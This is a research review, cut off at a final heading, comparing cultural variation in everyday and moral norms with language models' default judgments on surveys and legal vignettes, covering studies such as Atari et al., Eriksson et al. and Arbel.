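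Sousa, Allard and colleagues (2021), in *Folk Moral Objectivism*, suspected that participants imagined the Amazonian or alien judging a different act, such as a ritual to which the victim had consented. They repeated the study with extra questions, and the answers supported this suspicion. When they changed the stories to address this, participants again mostly thought that only one side could be right, particularly about harm that seemed unjust. All the participants lived in the United States, so the results do not show how people in other societies would answer.

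Sousa and colleagues also point out that "wrong everywhere" and "objectively wrong" are different ideas. Someone can believe that no radio station in the world should play Britney Spears and still regard this as a matter of personal taste. Turiel's test measures how widely people apply a judgment, but not what they think makes it correct.

### What the local word for "immoral" covers

Researchers who ask Chinese speakers whether something is immoral need a Chinese word for "immoral", and the usual translation is *bu daode*. In *Immorality East and West*, Buchtel, Guan and colleagues checked this translation with bilingual students in Hong Kong. Of 16 students asked to translate "immoral", 15 wrote *bu daode*. Another 31 students all preferred it to a word closer to "evil".

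Despite this agreement, people use the two words for different acts. Buchtel and colleagues asked students in Canada, Australia, Hong Kong, Beijing and Shanghai to complete the sentence "That person is really immoral. For example, he/she…". Killing was among the ten most common examples in Canada and Australia, but Chinese students almost never mentioned it. Spitting in the street was among the ten most common examples from Chinese students, but Canadian and Australian students almost never mentioned it.

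Killing may not be the first thing that comes to a Chinese student's mind. Buchtel and colleagues therefore gave new participants a list of 26 acts to sort into "immoral", "wrong, but immoral isn't the best word" and "not wrong at all". Dranseika, Berniūnas and Silius (2018), in *Immorality and Bu Daode, Unculturedness and Bu Wenming*, quote the most striking results. In Beijing, 70% of participants called spitting in the street immoral and 42% called killing a person immoral. Among Westerners, the figures were 11% and 81%.

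The students in Beijing could call murder wrong without calling it immoral. Similarly, few English speakers would describe a murderer as "rude", even though they think murder is wrong. Buchtel and colleagues link the Chinese usage to Confucian ethics, in which people show good character through courtesy in small daily matters, while criminal law deals with those far beyond the bounds of civility. A survey that asked only whether each act was "immoral" would wrongly suggest that people in Beijing object more to spitting than to killing.

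Dranseika and colleagues asked 349 people in the United States, mainland China and Lithuania to list either immoral or uncultured acts. Seven acts appeared in the top ten of both Chinese lists, and being loud, littering and spitting topped each. Only stealing appeared in both American top tens. Killing was on 82% of American lists of immoral acts and 38% of Lithuanian ones, but only one Chinese participant mentioned it. The researchers also tried two other Chinese terms, *bu lunli* ("unethical") and *bu hefa* ("illegal"), and concluded that neither was an adequate translation of "immoral".

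The word does not fully explain the difference, though, since people who share it can evidently learn to apply it to different acts. Students in Hong Kong answered the same Chinese question as those in Beijing and Shanghai, yet the acts they listed correlated significantly with the Western lists. Buchtel and colleagues attribute this to Hong Kong's mixed heritage, especially in moral education.

### Everyday behaviour in 90 societies

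In the Global Study of Everyday Norms, researchers asked 25,422 people in 90 societies how appropriate various acts were, avoiding the word "immoral" (Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues, 2025, *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*). The researchers combined 15 behaviours, such as kissing, arguing, eating and using a mobile phone, with 10 situations, such as a funeral, a job interview, a bus and a party. Each participant rated a random selection of the 150 combinations from 1 ("extremely inappropriate") to 6 ("extremely appropriate").

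People in different societies largely agreed on which acts were more appropriate than others, and ratings varied far more between situations than between societies. They also agreed on what was wrong with each act. Some participants said whether someone who disapproved of an act would mainly find it vulgar, inconsiderate or senseless. People saw kissing in a job interview as vulgar, laughing out loud in a library as inconsiderate, and reading a newspaper at the cinema as senseless.

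Eriksson and colleagues split the societies in half by their "individualistic morality", measured with questions such as whether it is better to cause someone pain or to be disloyal to one's family. Across the 150 combinations, the two halves' answers correlated at 0.96 for vulgarity, 0.92 for inconsiderateness and 0.88 for lack of sense.

Societies differed more in how strict they were. Scores for individualistic morality ranged from −1.9 in Ethiopia to 1.3 in Sweden, and each extra point was associated with ratings about 0.28 points more permissive. That implies a gap in ratings of roughly 0.9 points between Ethiopia and Sweden. More individualistic societies were also especially tolerant of vulgar behaviour but relatively strict about inconsiderate behaviour, though these effects were smaller. People in two societies can therefore agree that kissing in an interview is vulgar but disagree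 about how much that matters.

Two societies can rank acts in the same order and still disagree about whether a borderline act is appropriate. Suppose people in one society give three acts average ratings of 5.0, 3.9 and 2.0, where anything above 3.5 counts as appropriate. People in a stricter society rate each act 0.9 points lower, at 4.1, 3.0 and 1.1. The two sets of ratings are perfectly correlated, and both societies accept the first act and reject the third, but only the more lenient society accepts the second.

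The participants were not typical of their societies. Their average age was 27, at least 55% were students, and almost all answered online. Haidt and colleagues had warned that students in different countries may resemble one another more than they resemble their poorer neighbours. If so, a survey of students would exaggerate agreement between countries.

Some evidence weighs against this worry. Students and non-students hardly differed in individualistic morality, and the societies' average values on matters such as divorce and religion correlated well with those from representative surveys (0.72 and 0.81). *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026), which used the data to test language models, found that students' ratings were almost identical to the full sample's in the 54 societies with enough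 students to check. But students made up much of the full sample, and the non-students who answer an online survey may have little in common with the manual workers whom Haidt and colleagues interviewed.

The survey also omitted some topics on which opinions may have been strongest. To satisfy local ethics reviewers, the Saudi version left out kissing, and the Kuwaiti version left out both kissing and flirting.

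Societies' standards also change over time. Eriksson and colleagues compared ratings from 22 societies with answers given to the same questions in 2000–2003. Most ratings had changed little, but the changes were similar across countries. Crying had become more acceptable in all 22, and flirting less acceptable in about four-fifths of them. People had also become less tolerant of vulgar behaviour, although the researchers had predicted the opposite.

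### Whom should a car spare?

The Moral Machine, a website that Edmond Awad and colleagues launched in 2016, shows how much a shared preference can vary in strength. Visitors saw a driverless car that could not avoid killing someone, and chose which of two groups should die. The team collected about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories, and published the results in 2018. Visitors chose to take part and were disproportionately young, male and well educated, so they are not a representative sample of their countries' populations.

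Overall, people preferred to spare humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Awad and colleagues found that countries formed three broad groups. The preference for the young was strongest in a "Southern" group of mostly Latin American countries, weaker in a "Western" group, and much weaker still in an "Eastern" group that included Japan, Taiwan and Saudi Arabia.

If a car must hit either one child or one pensioner, people who prefer to save the young will save the child, however weak that preference is. If the choice is between one child and two pensioners, that preference conflicts with the preference for saving more lives, and the answer depends on which is stronger. People in two countries can therefore choose differently even though they share both preferences.

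## Whose judgments does a model give when no country is named?

People seldom say which country they have in mind when they ask a chatbot whether it is rude to argue on a bus, or whether a true but misleading answer is a lie. On a borderline case, the model's answer will fit some populations' judgments better than others'. A model's default judgment is the answer it gives when the prompt names no country or culture.

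Researchers have mostly studied models' default judgments with surveys about values and everyday behaviour, because people in dozens of countries have already answered them. A typical question is whether divorce is ever justifiable. These surveys are only indirect evidence about words such as "lie" or "violation", but they cover far more countries than any experiment on those words.

### From a survey to a ranking

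The usual method has three steps:

1. Put questions that people in many countries have answered to the model, usually several times each.
2. Calculate the distance between the model's answers and each population's answers.
3. Rank the populations from nearest to farthest.

The ranking depends on how researchers measure distance. Suppose a model and people in two invented countries rate how justifiable three acts are, from 1 (never) to 10 (always).

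| | White lie | Jumping a queue | Reading a partner's messages | Average gap from model | Correlation with model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 8 | 6 | 4 | | |
| Country G | 6 | 4 | 2 | 2 points | 1.00 |
| Country H | 7 | 7 | 5 | 1 point | 0.87 |

The model's ratings are closer to Country H's than to Country G's by average gap, but they correlate more strongly with G's. People in G rate everything two points lower than the model does, and a constant difference like that doesn't affect the correlation, whether people in G are actually stricter or just tend to give low numbers.

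Both measures compare averages, whereas *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compares the whole spread of answers. For example, a question might have four options in order, from "a great deal" to "not at all". A model puts 60% of its probability on the first option and 10% on the second, while 40% of people choose the first and 30% the second. The percentages for the other two options are the same. To match the people, 20% of the model's probability has to move one step, from the first option to the second. The largest possible distance is three steps, so the score is 1 − 0.2/3, or about 0.93, where 1 is a perfect match.

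When populations are ranked by how closely a model matches them, one always comes first, even if the model resembles none of them. Santurkar and colleagues put 1,498 questions from American opinion polls to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. They compared both the models and 60 demographic groups, such as Democrats and people over 65, with the American public as a whole. Every group was closer to the public than any model was.

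### What can distort the ranking

Small changes to how a question is asked can shift a model's answers by more than answers typically vary between countries. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 questions that people in 15 countries had answered. They reversed the order of the options, or asked for an option's wording instead of its number. Neither change affects what the question means, but the models' answers often shifted by more than the standard deviation between the countries' answers, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

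The options offered also affect a model's answers. Mazeika and colleagues forced GPT-4o to choose between saving people in one country and people in another, and reported that it valued human lives differently depending on the country. Khan and colleagues repeated the comparison for 11 countries and found that the model again favoured some countries when it had no neutral option, but chose "no preference" every time when it had one.

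A model that spreads its answers evenly over the options can also seem to represent a country well just because people there are divided. Suppose a model picks one of four options at random, each with a probability of 25%. In one country people split 30/25/25/20 over the options, and in another they split 70/20/5/5. By Santurkar and colleagues' measure, the random answers score 0.95 for the first country and 0.65 for the second.

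In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) gave 43 models 25 questions from the United States Census Bureau's yearly survey, such as whether the respondent has health insurance. Many models favoured whichever option was labelled "A". When the researchers averaged over different orders of the options, models that had only had their initial training on text chose the options nearly equally often on every question. GPT-4's answers came closest to those of the American population, but on 19 of the 25 questions they were still nearer to an even split.

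Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found the same pattern in opinion polls and in the World Values Survey, which asks people around the world about religion, family, politics and morals. These surveys are a more natural test of a model's opinions than questions about personal circumstances such as health insurance. Models again tended to look closest to whichever groups disagreed most among themselves. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) describes a related problem, in which models' answers for every country cluster near the middle of the scale, so countries with moderate averages appear well represented by default.

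Averages can also hide disagreement within a country. If half of a population rates an act 2 out of 10 and the other half rates it 8, a model that answers 5 matches the average but not the rating anyone gave. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) reports a survey of 15,000 people in five countries about which chatbot answers they preferred. Within each country, people disagreed considerably with one another.

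A model can also make the opposite error and present a majority view as unanimous. Santurkar and colleagues found that OpenAI's text-davinci-003 typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single answer, such as approval of Joe Biden. Its answers matched the most common view among liberals and moderates, but not the mix of views in either group.

A model that matches a country's judgments on one subject may not match them on another. Khan and colleagues grouped 65 countries by six broad cultural dimensions, such as individualism and acceptance of unequal power. When they used only one or two of the dimensions, the resulting groups resembled the full grouping little more than they would by chance. This was true of both people's survey answers and the models' answers. Evidence that a model judges divorce as Americans do is therefore weak evidence that it agrees with them about whether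 someone broke a rule.

### GPT and the World Values Survey

The best-known early study of default judgments across countries is *Which Humans?* (2023), by Atari, Xue and colleagues. They gave the World Values Survey to an OpenAI model that they identify only as "GPT" and collected 1,000 answers to each question. They compared these with the answers of 94,278 people in 65 nations on 262 variables.

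For each nation, they calculated a similarity score, the correlation between GPT's answers and people's average answers. They then compared these scores with an existing measure of cultural distance from the United States, available for 49 of the nations. Similarity tended to fall as cultural distance rose, with a correlation of −0.70. Squaring this figure gives 0.49, so cultural distance accounts statistically for about half of the variation in the scores.

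A separate analysis grouped nations by their answers and placed GPT nearest to the United States and Uruguay, and farthest from countries such as Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan. GPT also resembled people in WEIRD societies on a task with no moral content, in which participants choose which two of three things, such as hair, a beard and shampoo, belong together. WEIRD participants more often pair hair with beard, because both are the same kind of thing, while people elsewhere more often pair hair with shampoo. GPT's answers were closest to those of people in the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland.

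Evenly spread answers are less of a problem here, because random answers would give every question a similar average and so should not correlate strongly with any nation's answers. Separating culture from wealth is harder. The similarity scores correlated at 0.85 with both national income per person and the United Nations' index of human development, and at 0.69 with internet access. GPT may therefore have resembled people in rich countries generally, rather than Americans in particular. It was also an outlier from every human population on two of the main dimensions along which nations' answers varied, so even the most similar nations were an imperfect match.

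*Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023) reports a similar result for five models, whose answers favoured the values of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. The researchers cautioned that the result might depend on the prompts being in English and on their exact wording.

### Americans, or a model's idea of Americans?

A test of newer models complicates the claim that models judge like Americans. In 2026 Eriksson and colleagues asked four models to rate the 150 combinations of behaviour and situation, such as singing on a bus, from the Global Study of Everyday Norms. The scale ran from −2.5 (extremely inappropriate) to 2.5 (extremely appropriate). The prompt did not name a society, so the ratings are the models' default judgments.

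The researchers also asked each model to estimate how people in each of the study's 90 societies would rate the combinations. They could therefore compare a model's default judgments with its own estimates for a society and with the ratings people there gave.

In the first comparison, the models' default ratings were clearly closest to their own estimates for the United States. The table shows the average distance, in points on the scale, between each model's default ratings and its own estimates.

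| Model | Named society with the nearest estimates | Distance from that society's estimates | Distance from the average estimate for all 90 societies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | United States | 0.11 | 0.19 |
| GPT-5.4 | United States | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Australia | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | United States | 0.11 | 0.23 |

For Claude Opus 4.6, the United States was the second nearest, at 0.17. The estimates for Canada, Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom were also among the nearest. Models may assume an English-speaking setting when a question is in English, which would help to explain the pattern. The models did not portray the United States as typical, so a bland default that happened to resemble a typical country would not explain it. When Eriksson and colleagues ranked the 90 sets of estimates by closeness to the average of the others, the United States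 came between 40th and 81st, depending on the model.

The second comparison was much less clear. The researchers ranked the 90 societies by how close people's real ratings were to each model's default ratings, and Americans came between 4th and 24th, depending on the model. Fourth is still very close, but for every model, people in at least three other societies gave ratings closer to its default.

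An invented example shows how both results can be true. Each figure is a rating of singing on a bus.

| | Rating |
|---|---|
| Model, no country named | −0.6 |
| Model's estimate for Americans | −0.5 |
| Surveyed Americans | 0.2 |
| Surveyed people in Country J | −0.6 |

When no country is named, the model's judgment is almost the same as its estimate for Americans. But Americans are more tolerant of singing than that estimate implies, and the model's default judgment instead matches that of people in Country J.

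A developer who wants to know whether Americans would accept the judgment a model gives when no country is named would have to survey Americans. If the developer instead asked the same model how Americans would judge the case, the two answers would probably match, and the developer might wrongly conclude that Americans would agree.

Eriksson and colleagues ranked the surveyed societies by the average gap between each society's ratings and the models', so general strictness affects the ranking. When the models estimated ratings for named societies, they were 0.19 to 0.64 points stricter on average than the people in those societies. If their default ratings were also stricter than people's ratings, societies with strict norms would rank closer to the models for that reason alone. The ranks might also change with a more representative group of Americans, since the study's sample was mostly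 students.

Eriksson and colleagues' result is compatible with Atari and colleagues' finding. Atari and colleagues compared broad values, using a correlation that does not measure strictness, while Eriksson and colleagues compared ratings of everyday behaviour. A model's answers could match most Americans' views on religion and divorce but mispredict how they feel about singing on a bus.

### Models made in China

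If a model's default judgments came mainly from its developer's home country, Chinese models should answer more like Chinese people. Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, tested this with ten Chinese models, from companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Baidu, and ten American ones.

The researchers used two surveys. The first is a moral questionnaire that asks people to rate how well 36 statements describe them, such as "I think children should be taught to be loyal to their country". The second has 19 questions from the World Values Survey about whether acts such as divorce, euthanasia and tax cheating are justifiable. They ran each survey 20 times per model and condition. They then adjusted every person's and every model's ratings to have the same average and spread, so that a habit of giving high numbers would not affect the results, and compared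 the patterns of ratings.

All the models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. On the World Values Survey questions, the models' similarity to Americans was about 0.30 higher than their similarity to Chinese participants, on a scale from −1 to 1. The gap was only about 0.03 smaller for Chinese-made models than for American-made ones. On the moral questionnaire, the maker's country made no detectable difference. Asking in Chinese, or telling the model that it was Chinese, moved its answers closer to those of Chinese participants, but most of the gap remained.

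On the moral questionnaire, the clearest source of the gap was care, meaning concern about harm to others. Americans and models gave statements about care their highest ratings, while Chinese participants gave them average ones. Leaving these statements out removed about a third of the gap. On the World Values Survey, no single question accounted for more than about a tenth of the gap. The models and the Americans were more accepting of homosexuality and casual sex than the Chinese participants were, and less accepting of beating children and of claiming government benefits without being entitled to them.

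Haslett and colleagues found that, on the moral questionnaire, the average Chinese ratings were slightly more similar to individual Americans' ratings than to individual Chinese people's. The average was therefore not a good guide to what a Chinese participant would say. The researchers concluded that this could not explain their main finding, because each of the 20 models leaned towards Americans substantially more than the Chinese average did.

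Five models refused to answer some of the World Values Survey questions, such as the one about abortion, so the main comparison on that survey covers only fifteen models. Haslett and colleagues compared only two populations, so a model they found to be closer to Americans than to Chinese people might be closer still to Swedes.

Luther and Brown (2025) reached a similar conclusion about DeepSeek in *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior*, using a different survey that scores countries on the six cultural dimensions Khan and colleagues used. They gave the survey to two DeepSeek models and four OpenAI models in English and Chinese, both with and without an instruction to answer as someone from the United States or China. Both DeepSeek models scored closer to the United States in all six conditions, even when the prompt was in Chinese and named China.

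The OpenAI models varied more. GPT-5's answers were close to Americans'. GPT-4's answers in English were closer to Chinese people's, though not very close to either group's, and GPT-4.1's answers in Chinese closely matched Chinese people's. Models therefore often lean American, but not always. To get the models to answer, Luther and Brown reworded the questions to ask what "the average person" feels, so their results may show whom each model treats as average rather than the model's own judgments of right and wrong.

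### Asking in another language

The language of a prompt changes models' answers, but it doesn't reliably move them closer to the judgments of the people who speak it. A user in Cairo will often write in Arabic without mentioning Egypt, and the Arabic alone may not offset the models' American lean.

*Clash of Languages* (2026) reports that the point models treat as politically neutral shifts with the language of the prompt. When 16 languages were grouped by the models' answers, the groups barely matched a standard division of the world into civilizations, such as Western, Islamic and Hindu. Across 330 reasonable ways of doing the analysis, the median score was 0.03 on an index where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 means identical groups. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) likewise found only sparse and inconsistent links between models' moral decisions in a language and the values of the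 communities that speak it.

Language may matter most when a question leaves something unstated. In *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?*, Powdthavee (2026) gave six models moral dilemmas in nine languages, from Danish to Bengali. Some dilemmas named a problem with an institution, such as an informal payment to an official. Others described similar situations without naming the problem, and a third group concerned private matters, such as deceiving a friend.

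The models' ratings varied significantly more between languages than they did for private matters when the prompt didn't name the problem, but not significantly more when it did. In some of the unnamed cases, such as those about officials who exploit the public, the models judged more strictly in Danish and Japanese than in Hindi and Bengali. Powdthavee suggests that languages reflect how well their speakers' institutions work, and that training teaches models to give a uniform answer when they recognize a word such as "bribe".

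The evidence for this explanation is limited. The planned comparison between named and unnamed problems narrowly missed statistical significance. Across all nine languages, differences in the models' judgments did not correlate significantly with differences in institutions, and a link appeared only after Powdthavee excluded Chinese. Like survey participants, a model might also assume different facts in different languages, such as whether an official expects payment, rather than apply a different standard.

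Chinese was an exception because the models judged much the same in Chinese as in Danish, even though Denmark's and China's institutions differed the most in the study. This fits Haslett and colleagues' finding that models still lean towards Americans when they answer in Chinese.

### Where the lean comes from

Developers publish little about their training data, so the evidence about causes is indirect. A model first learns from a huge collection of text. Its developer then trains it on example answers, and usually also on people's choices between pairs of answers. Developers' policies about harm and sensitive subjects affect the data used in those later stages. Each part of this process could favour some populations' judgments.

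Atari and colleagues sum up their explanation as "WEIRD in, WEIRD out". People in WEIRD societies write a disproportionate share of the text on the internet, and about half of all internet text is in English, according to an estimate that Haslett and colleagues cite. Companies in China and the United States both need as much text as they can get, so this skew would explain why their models lean the same way.

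The text that models learn from does not obviously explain a lean towards educated people. Santurkar and colleagues compared models that had learned only from text with models that had gone through further training. The text-only models' answers were closest to those of moderate, low-income, and Protestant or Catholic Americans. But Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues point out that these groups' poll answers were also the most evenly spread. The match may therefore show only that text-only models answer multiple-choice questions nearly at random, in which case it is little evidence of who wrote the text.

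After further training on human feedback, OpenAI's models in the same study came closest to Americans who were liberal, well educated and well off. This matched OpenAI's published description of the people it paid to judge answers for an earlier system, who were mostly young, white or Southeast Asian, and college-educated. Almost none were 65 or over, and the models matched people of that age poorly. If the feedback made the models favor these views, the judges' education and age may matter as much as their nationality, since many of them were probably not from Western countries.

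The later model text-davinci-003 matched both poorer and wealthier Americans less well than the text-only model davinci did. The score for those with incomes below $30,000 fell from 0.80 to 0.69, and the score for those with at least $100,000 fell from 0.78 to 0.71. Because its match with poorer people fell further, text-davinci-003 was closest to the wealthy.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suspect that the method could have produced this shift too. Their argument is less convincing for text-davinci-003, which put nearly all its probability on one option instead of spreading it evenly. Santurkar and colleagues had also checked that their results held when they changed the order of the options. Even if the shift is real, human feedback alone cannot explain it, because a model that AI21 Labs had tuned with human feedback still resembled the text-only models.

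More recent work suggests that the examples a model learns to imitate matter more than people's choices between answers. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) trained small versions of the open models Llama 3 and Qwen 3 and tested them repeatedly during training on 550 questions about subjects such as immigration and abortion. Another model classified each answer as supporting, opposing or neutral.

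The training examples quickly set the models' positions. WildChat contains real conversations with GPT-3.5, which often gave neutral answers. Training a Llama model on these conversations raised its average probability of answering neutrally about immigration by 0.38. When trained instead on Alpaca, a collection of computer-generated examples, the same model became more likely to support immigration.

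Training on people's preferences then changed these positions relatively little. In the usual preference datasets, the chosen and rejected answers took nearly the same position, so the model could learn little about values from them. When Bhatia and colleagues built pairs of answers that differed in values, this training could change the model's positions substantially. People who give feedback can therefore influence a model's values, but only if the developer shows them answers that take different positions.

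These findings make it more plausible that, as Haslett and colleagues also suggest, DeepSeek may have picked up its lean from OpenAI's models. OpenAI has alleged that DeepSeek trained on their output. A model trained on another's answers could pick up its lean along with its skills, as the models trained on WildChat picked up GPT-3.5's neutrality. But this would explain only how the lean spreads, not where the first model got it. The evidence is also indirect, because Bhatia and colleagues tested political subjects, not similarity to different countries.

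Developers commonly train models to be harmless, and avoiding harm is close to what the moral questionnaire measures as care. Haslett and colleagues suggest that this training could push any company's model towards the American answers on that questionnaire, but they doubt that it also explains the World Values Survey results. A policy against harm also has to assume what counts as harm. Counting the beating of children as harm, for instance, takes a side in a disagreement that the survey found between Americans and Chinese people.

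Chinese-made models still answered more like Americans, even though the Chinese government requires companies to build "socialist core values" into their models. Such rules may matter more on politically sensitive subjects. Powdthavee cites evidence that Chinese-made models moderate what they say about corruption and government, and suggests this as another reason why answers in Chinese differed from those in the other languages.

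Models' default judgments seem more likely to come from causes that many developers share than from any one company's decisions. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, all 21 models tested gave answers that suited the same 41% of people's preferences. Training on similar text or on borrowed example answers could produce this uniformity. Human feedback is a more likely cause of the older OpenAI models' lean toward the views of educated and liberal people, though the evidence comes only from Americans and from models OpenAI has since replaced. To separate the causes, a developer could give one model the same multi-country survey after each stage of training, with the options in random order, and see when the lean appears.

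## Do models classify legal cases as lay people do, and which lay people?

To test whether models agree with people about who broke a rule or consented to a contract, researchers have given models legal stories that earlier experimenters gave to people. This is a more direct test than surveys about divorce or singing on buses, which cannot show whether models and people agree on such questions. Models mostly respond to the same features of a case as people, but they often differ in how strongly they respond and in the verdict they reach.

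### Old experiments, new participants

In *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning*, Almeida, Nunes and colleagues (2023) reran eight published experiments on GPT-4, Gemini Pro, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2, which newer models have since replaced. One experiment tested why people treat a morally abnormal act as more of a cause than a normal one. Others used rules whose letter and purpose conflict, and the models' answers to these correlated very highly with people's. How closely the models matched people varied by experiment, and GPT-4 came closest overall.

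Even where the correlation was high, models tended to exaggerate the effects found in people. This is partly because one model's repeated answers vary less than the answers of different people. Researchers often measure an effect against the spread of the answers. If a change to the story raises the average rating by one point, the effect size is 1 when the standard deviation is 1, but 2 when the standard deviation is 0.5.

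Almeida and colleagues tested whether models match "ordinary people", without specifying a country. They also mentioned the rival idea that models might match experts better because the models have learned which sources to trust. They did not test this idea, partly because many of the best-known legal experiments had only lay participants.

### Understanding or memory?

Models' training data may include published stories and people's answers to them, so Nunes and colleagues wrote new versions of the stories about rules after that data had been collected. For example, a story about a man who takes a naughty monkey into a restaurant that bans dogs became one about a woman who takes in a squawking parrot. The 115 human participants, recruited through the online survey platform Prolific, read either the old or the new stories in English. Nunes and colleagues give the participants' average age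 (36) but not their country.

A rule's letter and purpose both affected all four models' verdicts on the new stories as well as the old. In an unplanned result, people gave slightly less weight to the letter in the new stories, and so did every model. A model that only recalled published answers could not have reproduced this difference, because no one had observed it yet. However, the new stories used the same four rules, about dogs, vehicles, shoes and shooting wild animals, so the experiment is better evidence against word-for-word recall than it is for models' ability to apply an unfamiliar rule.

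Another test used time pressure. In an earlier experiment, people relied more on a rule's purpose when they had four seconds to answer and more on its letter when they had to wait 15 seconds. Nunes and colleagues gave models the same time conditions as instructions, which didn't change how long the models took to process the question. The instructions didn't affect GPT-4o's or Llama 3.2's answers. Among four newer and smaller models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the human pattern, which may mean that they had memorized it. Nunes and colleagues count being unaffected by the instructions as a sign of competence, because a model that isn't short of time has no reason to answer as if it were. On this view, a model can understand a concept without matching people's answers.

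The models' answers also varied less than people's, even though Nunes and colleagues had adjusted each model's randomness setting to match the spread of people's answers as closely as possible. The typical standard deviation on the seven-point scale was 1.16 for people and between 0.57 and 0.70 for the models, though the gap was statistically significant for only two of the four models.

### What a correlation of 0.91 can hide

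Nunes and colleagues compared the newer models' average ratings with people's across 32 combinations of story and case. The median correlation was 0.91, and the lowest was 0.78, even when they reworded the instructions or reversed the scale.

Half of those combinations were easy, such as dirty boots or clean bare feet in a flat where shoes are forbidden. Getting these right is enough to produce a high correlation. The invented countries E and F lean in opposite directions on that rule, yet their answers to the four cases also correlate at 0.91. A correlation this high therefore does not show that a model agrees with people about the borderline cases.

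### A hidden fee

*The Generative Reasonable Person* (Arbel, 2025) compared models with both lay people and legal professionals. American legal cases often depend on what a "reasonable person" would do or understand. To test whether models could estimate this, Arbel reran three American experiments in English and told the models to play ordinary Americans, such as a married Protestant homeowner who leans Democrat.

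In one story, a customer hears that a service has no fee, and a flyer repeats this, but the fine print authorizes a charge of $2.99 for each payment. The original researchers asked lay people and a legally trained group to rate how much the customer had consented, how fair the fee was, and how likely a court was to enforce it. Arbel describes the legally trained group in the text as coming from Harvard and Yale law schools, but in a footnote as clerks in California courts. Lay people saw more consent than the legally trained group did, and thought a court was more likely to enforce the fee.

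When Arbel combined the three ratings, five of the eight models were closer to the lay people, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Mistral Medium were closer to the professionals. If each model were equally likely to be closer to either group, five or more would be closer to the lay people 36% of the time, so this is weak evidence that models in general are closer to lay people. All eight models and both groups rated enforcement highest and fairness lowest, so that order doesn't show which group the models resemble more. Taking the ratings separately, the models matched lay people on enforcement, fell between the two groups on consent, and were nearer the professionals on fairness.

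The roles also brought the average model about 0.3 points closer to lay people on each question, so the result does not describe models' default judgments.

In Arbel's other two experiments, models usually responded to the same factors as people, but to a different degree. One experiment was about someone who causes an accident after failing to take a precaution. The table shows how many points each factor added to negligence ratings on a 21-point scale.

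| Factor | People | Models playing a role |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of people take the precaution, not 10% | 4.98 | 9.71 |
| The precaution is cheap, not costly | 1.11 (not significant) | 4.41 |

Common practice affected the judgments of models and lay people more than cost did, although law textbooks emphasize cost. But both factors had a far larger effect on the models than on people.

In the remaining experiment, a shop assistant either misrepresents a product to a customer, or describes it truthfully but falsely promises the reward points that the customer wants. People rated consent higher when the lie was about the points, and so did seven of the eight models. On a scale from 1 to 7, however, people's average rating for that lie was 4.72, slightly on the side of consent, while the models' average was 2.42, clearly on the side of no consent.

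### A sympathetic defendant

Arbel's legal professionals answered a survey rather than deciding a case. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-4o an appeal by a military leader convicted of aiding war crimes in the former Yugoslavia. They compared its decisions with those of 31 US federal judges and 91 law students, who had worked from the same English materials in earlier experiments.

The cases varied in whether an earlier ruling supported upholding or reversing the conviction, and in whether the defendant had expressed deep regret and worked for reconciliation or had publicly ridiculed the tribunal. Legally, the ruling should affect the decision, but sympathy for the defendant should not.

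GPT-4o and the students followed the earlier ruling and ignored sympathy for the defendant, but sympathy swayed the judges. The gap was widest when the defendant was sympathetic but the ruling supported conviction. GPT-4o upheld the conviction in all 25 runs, compared with 91% of students and 40% of judges. The judges' figure is very uncertain because there were only about eight judges for each version of the case.

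GPT-4o resembled the students more in its verdicts than in its reasons. It mentioned precedent in 99% of its explanations, compared with 63% for students and 61% for judges. Students discussed policy in 63% of their explanations, while GPT-4o never did.

Posner and Saran then ran the case 14 more times with different models and settings. In 12 of these reruns, the model was closer to the students than to the judges, and the two exceptions both involved GPT-4.1. Even so, Gemini 3 Pro's rates of upholding convictions differed from the students' by 33 percentage points on average, more than the 21 points that separated GPT-4o from the judges.

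Some newer models' decisions did vary with how sympathetic the defendant was. Posner and Saran suggest that these models could pick up subtle details because they were given the full documents, while GPT-4o was given summaries of the longest ones. Yet the details about the defendant's character were in the statement of facts and the lawyers' briefs, which GPT-4o had also received in full. Telling GPT-4o to consider sympathy did not change its decisions. Sympathy had an effect only when GPT-4o assessed the trial court's ruling as a legal scholar, and then it supported convicting the sympathetic defendant more, the opposite of the judges' pattern.

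### Why the two findings are compatible

Models can answer a question about a fee more like lay people than like lawyers, and decide an appeal more like law students than like judges. Law students have less legal expertise than federal judges but more than the general public. Posner and Saran had no lay participants, so their results cannot show whether GPT-4o was closer to the students than to the general public.

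The tasks also differed. Arbel's models played consumers and rated a fee, while GPT-4o played a judge and applied precedent. A model might well answer differently in the two roles.

Both findings could still come partly from a belief that legal texts settle disputes. Lay people thought the fine print more binding than the professionals did, and students followed precedent more closely than judges did. Posner and Saran suggest that models learn this official view of law from their training text, where it outweighs scholars' more sceptical accounts. That would bring a model's answers closer to those of the less experienced group in each study, but it would not explain why models' ratings of the fee's fairness were closer to the professionals'. Giving the same appeal to lay people, students, judges and models would test this idea better.

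### Verdicts that change with the wording

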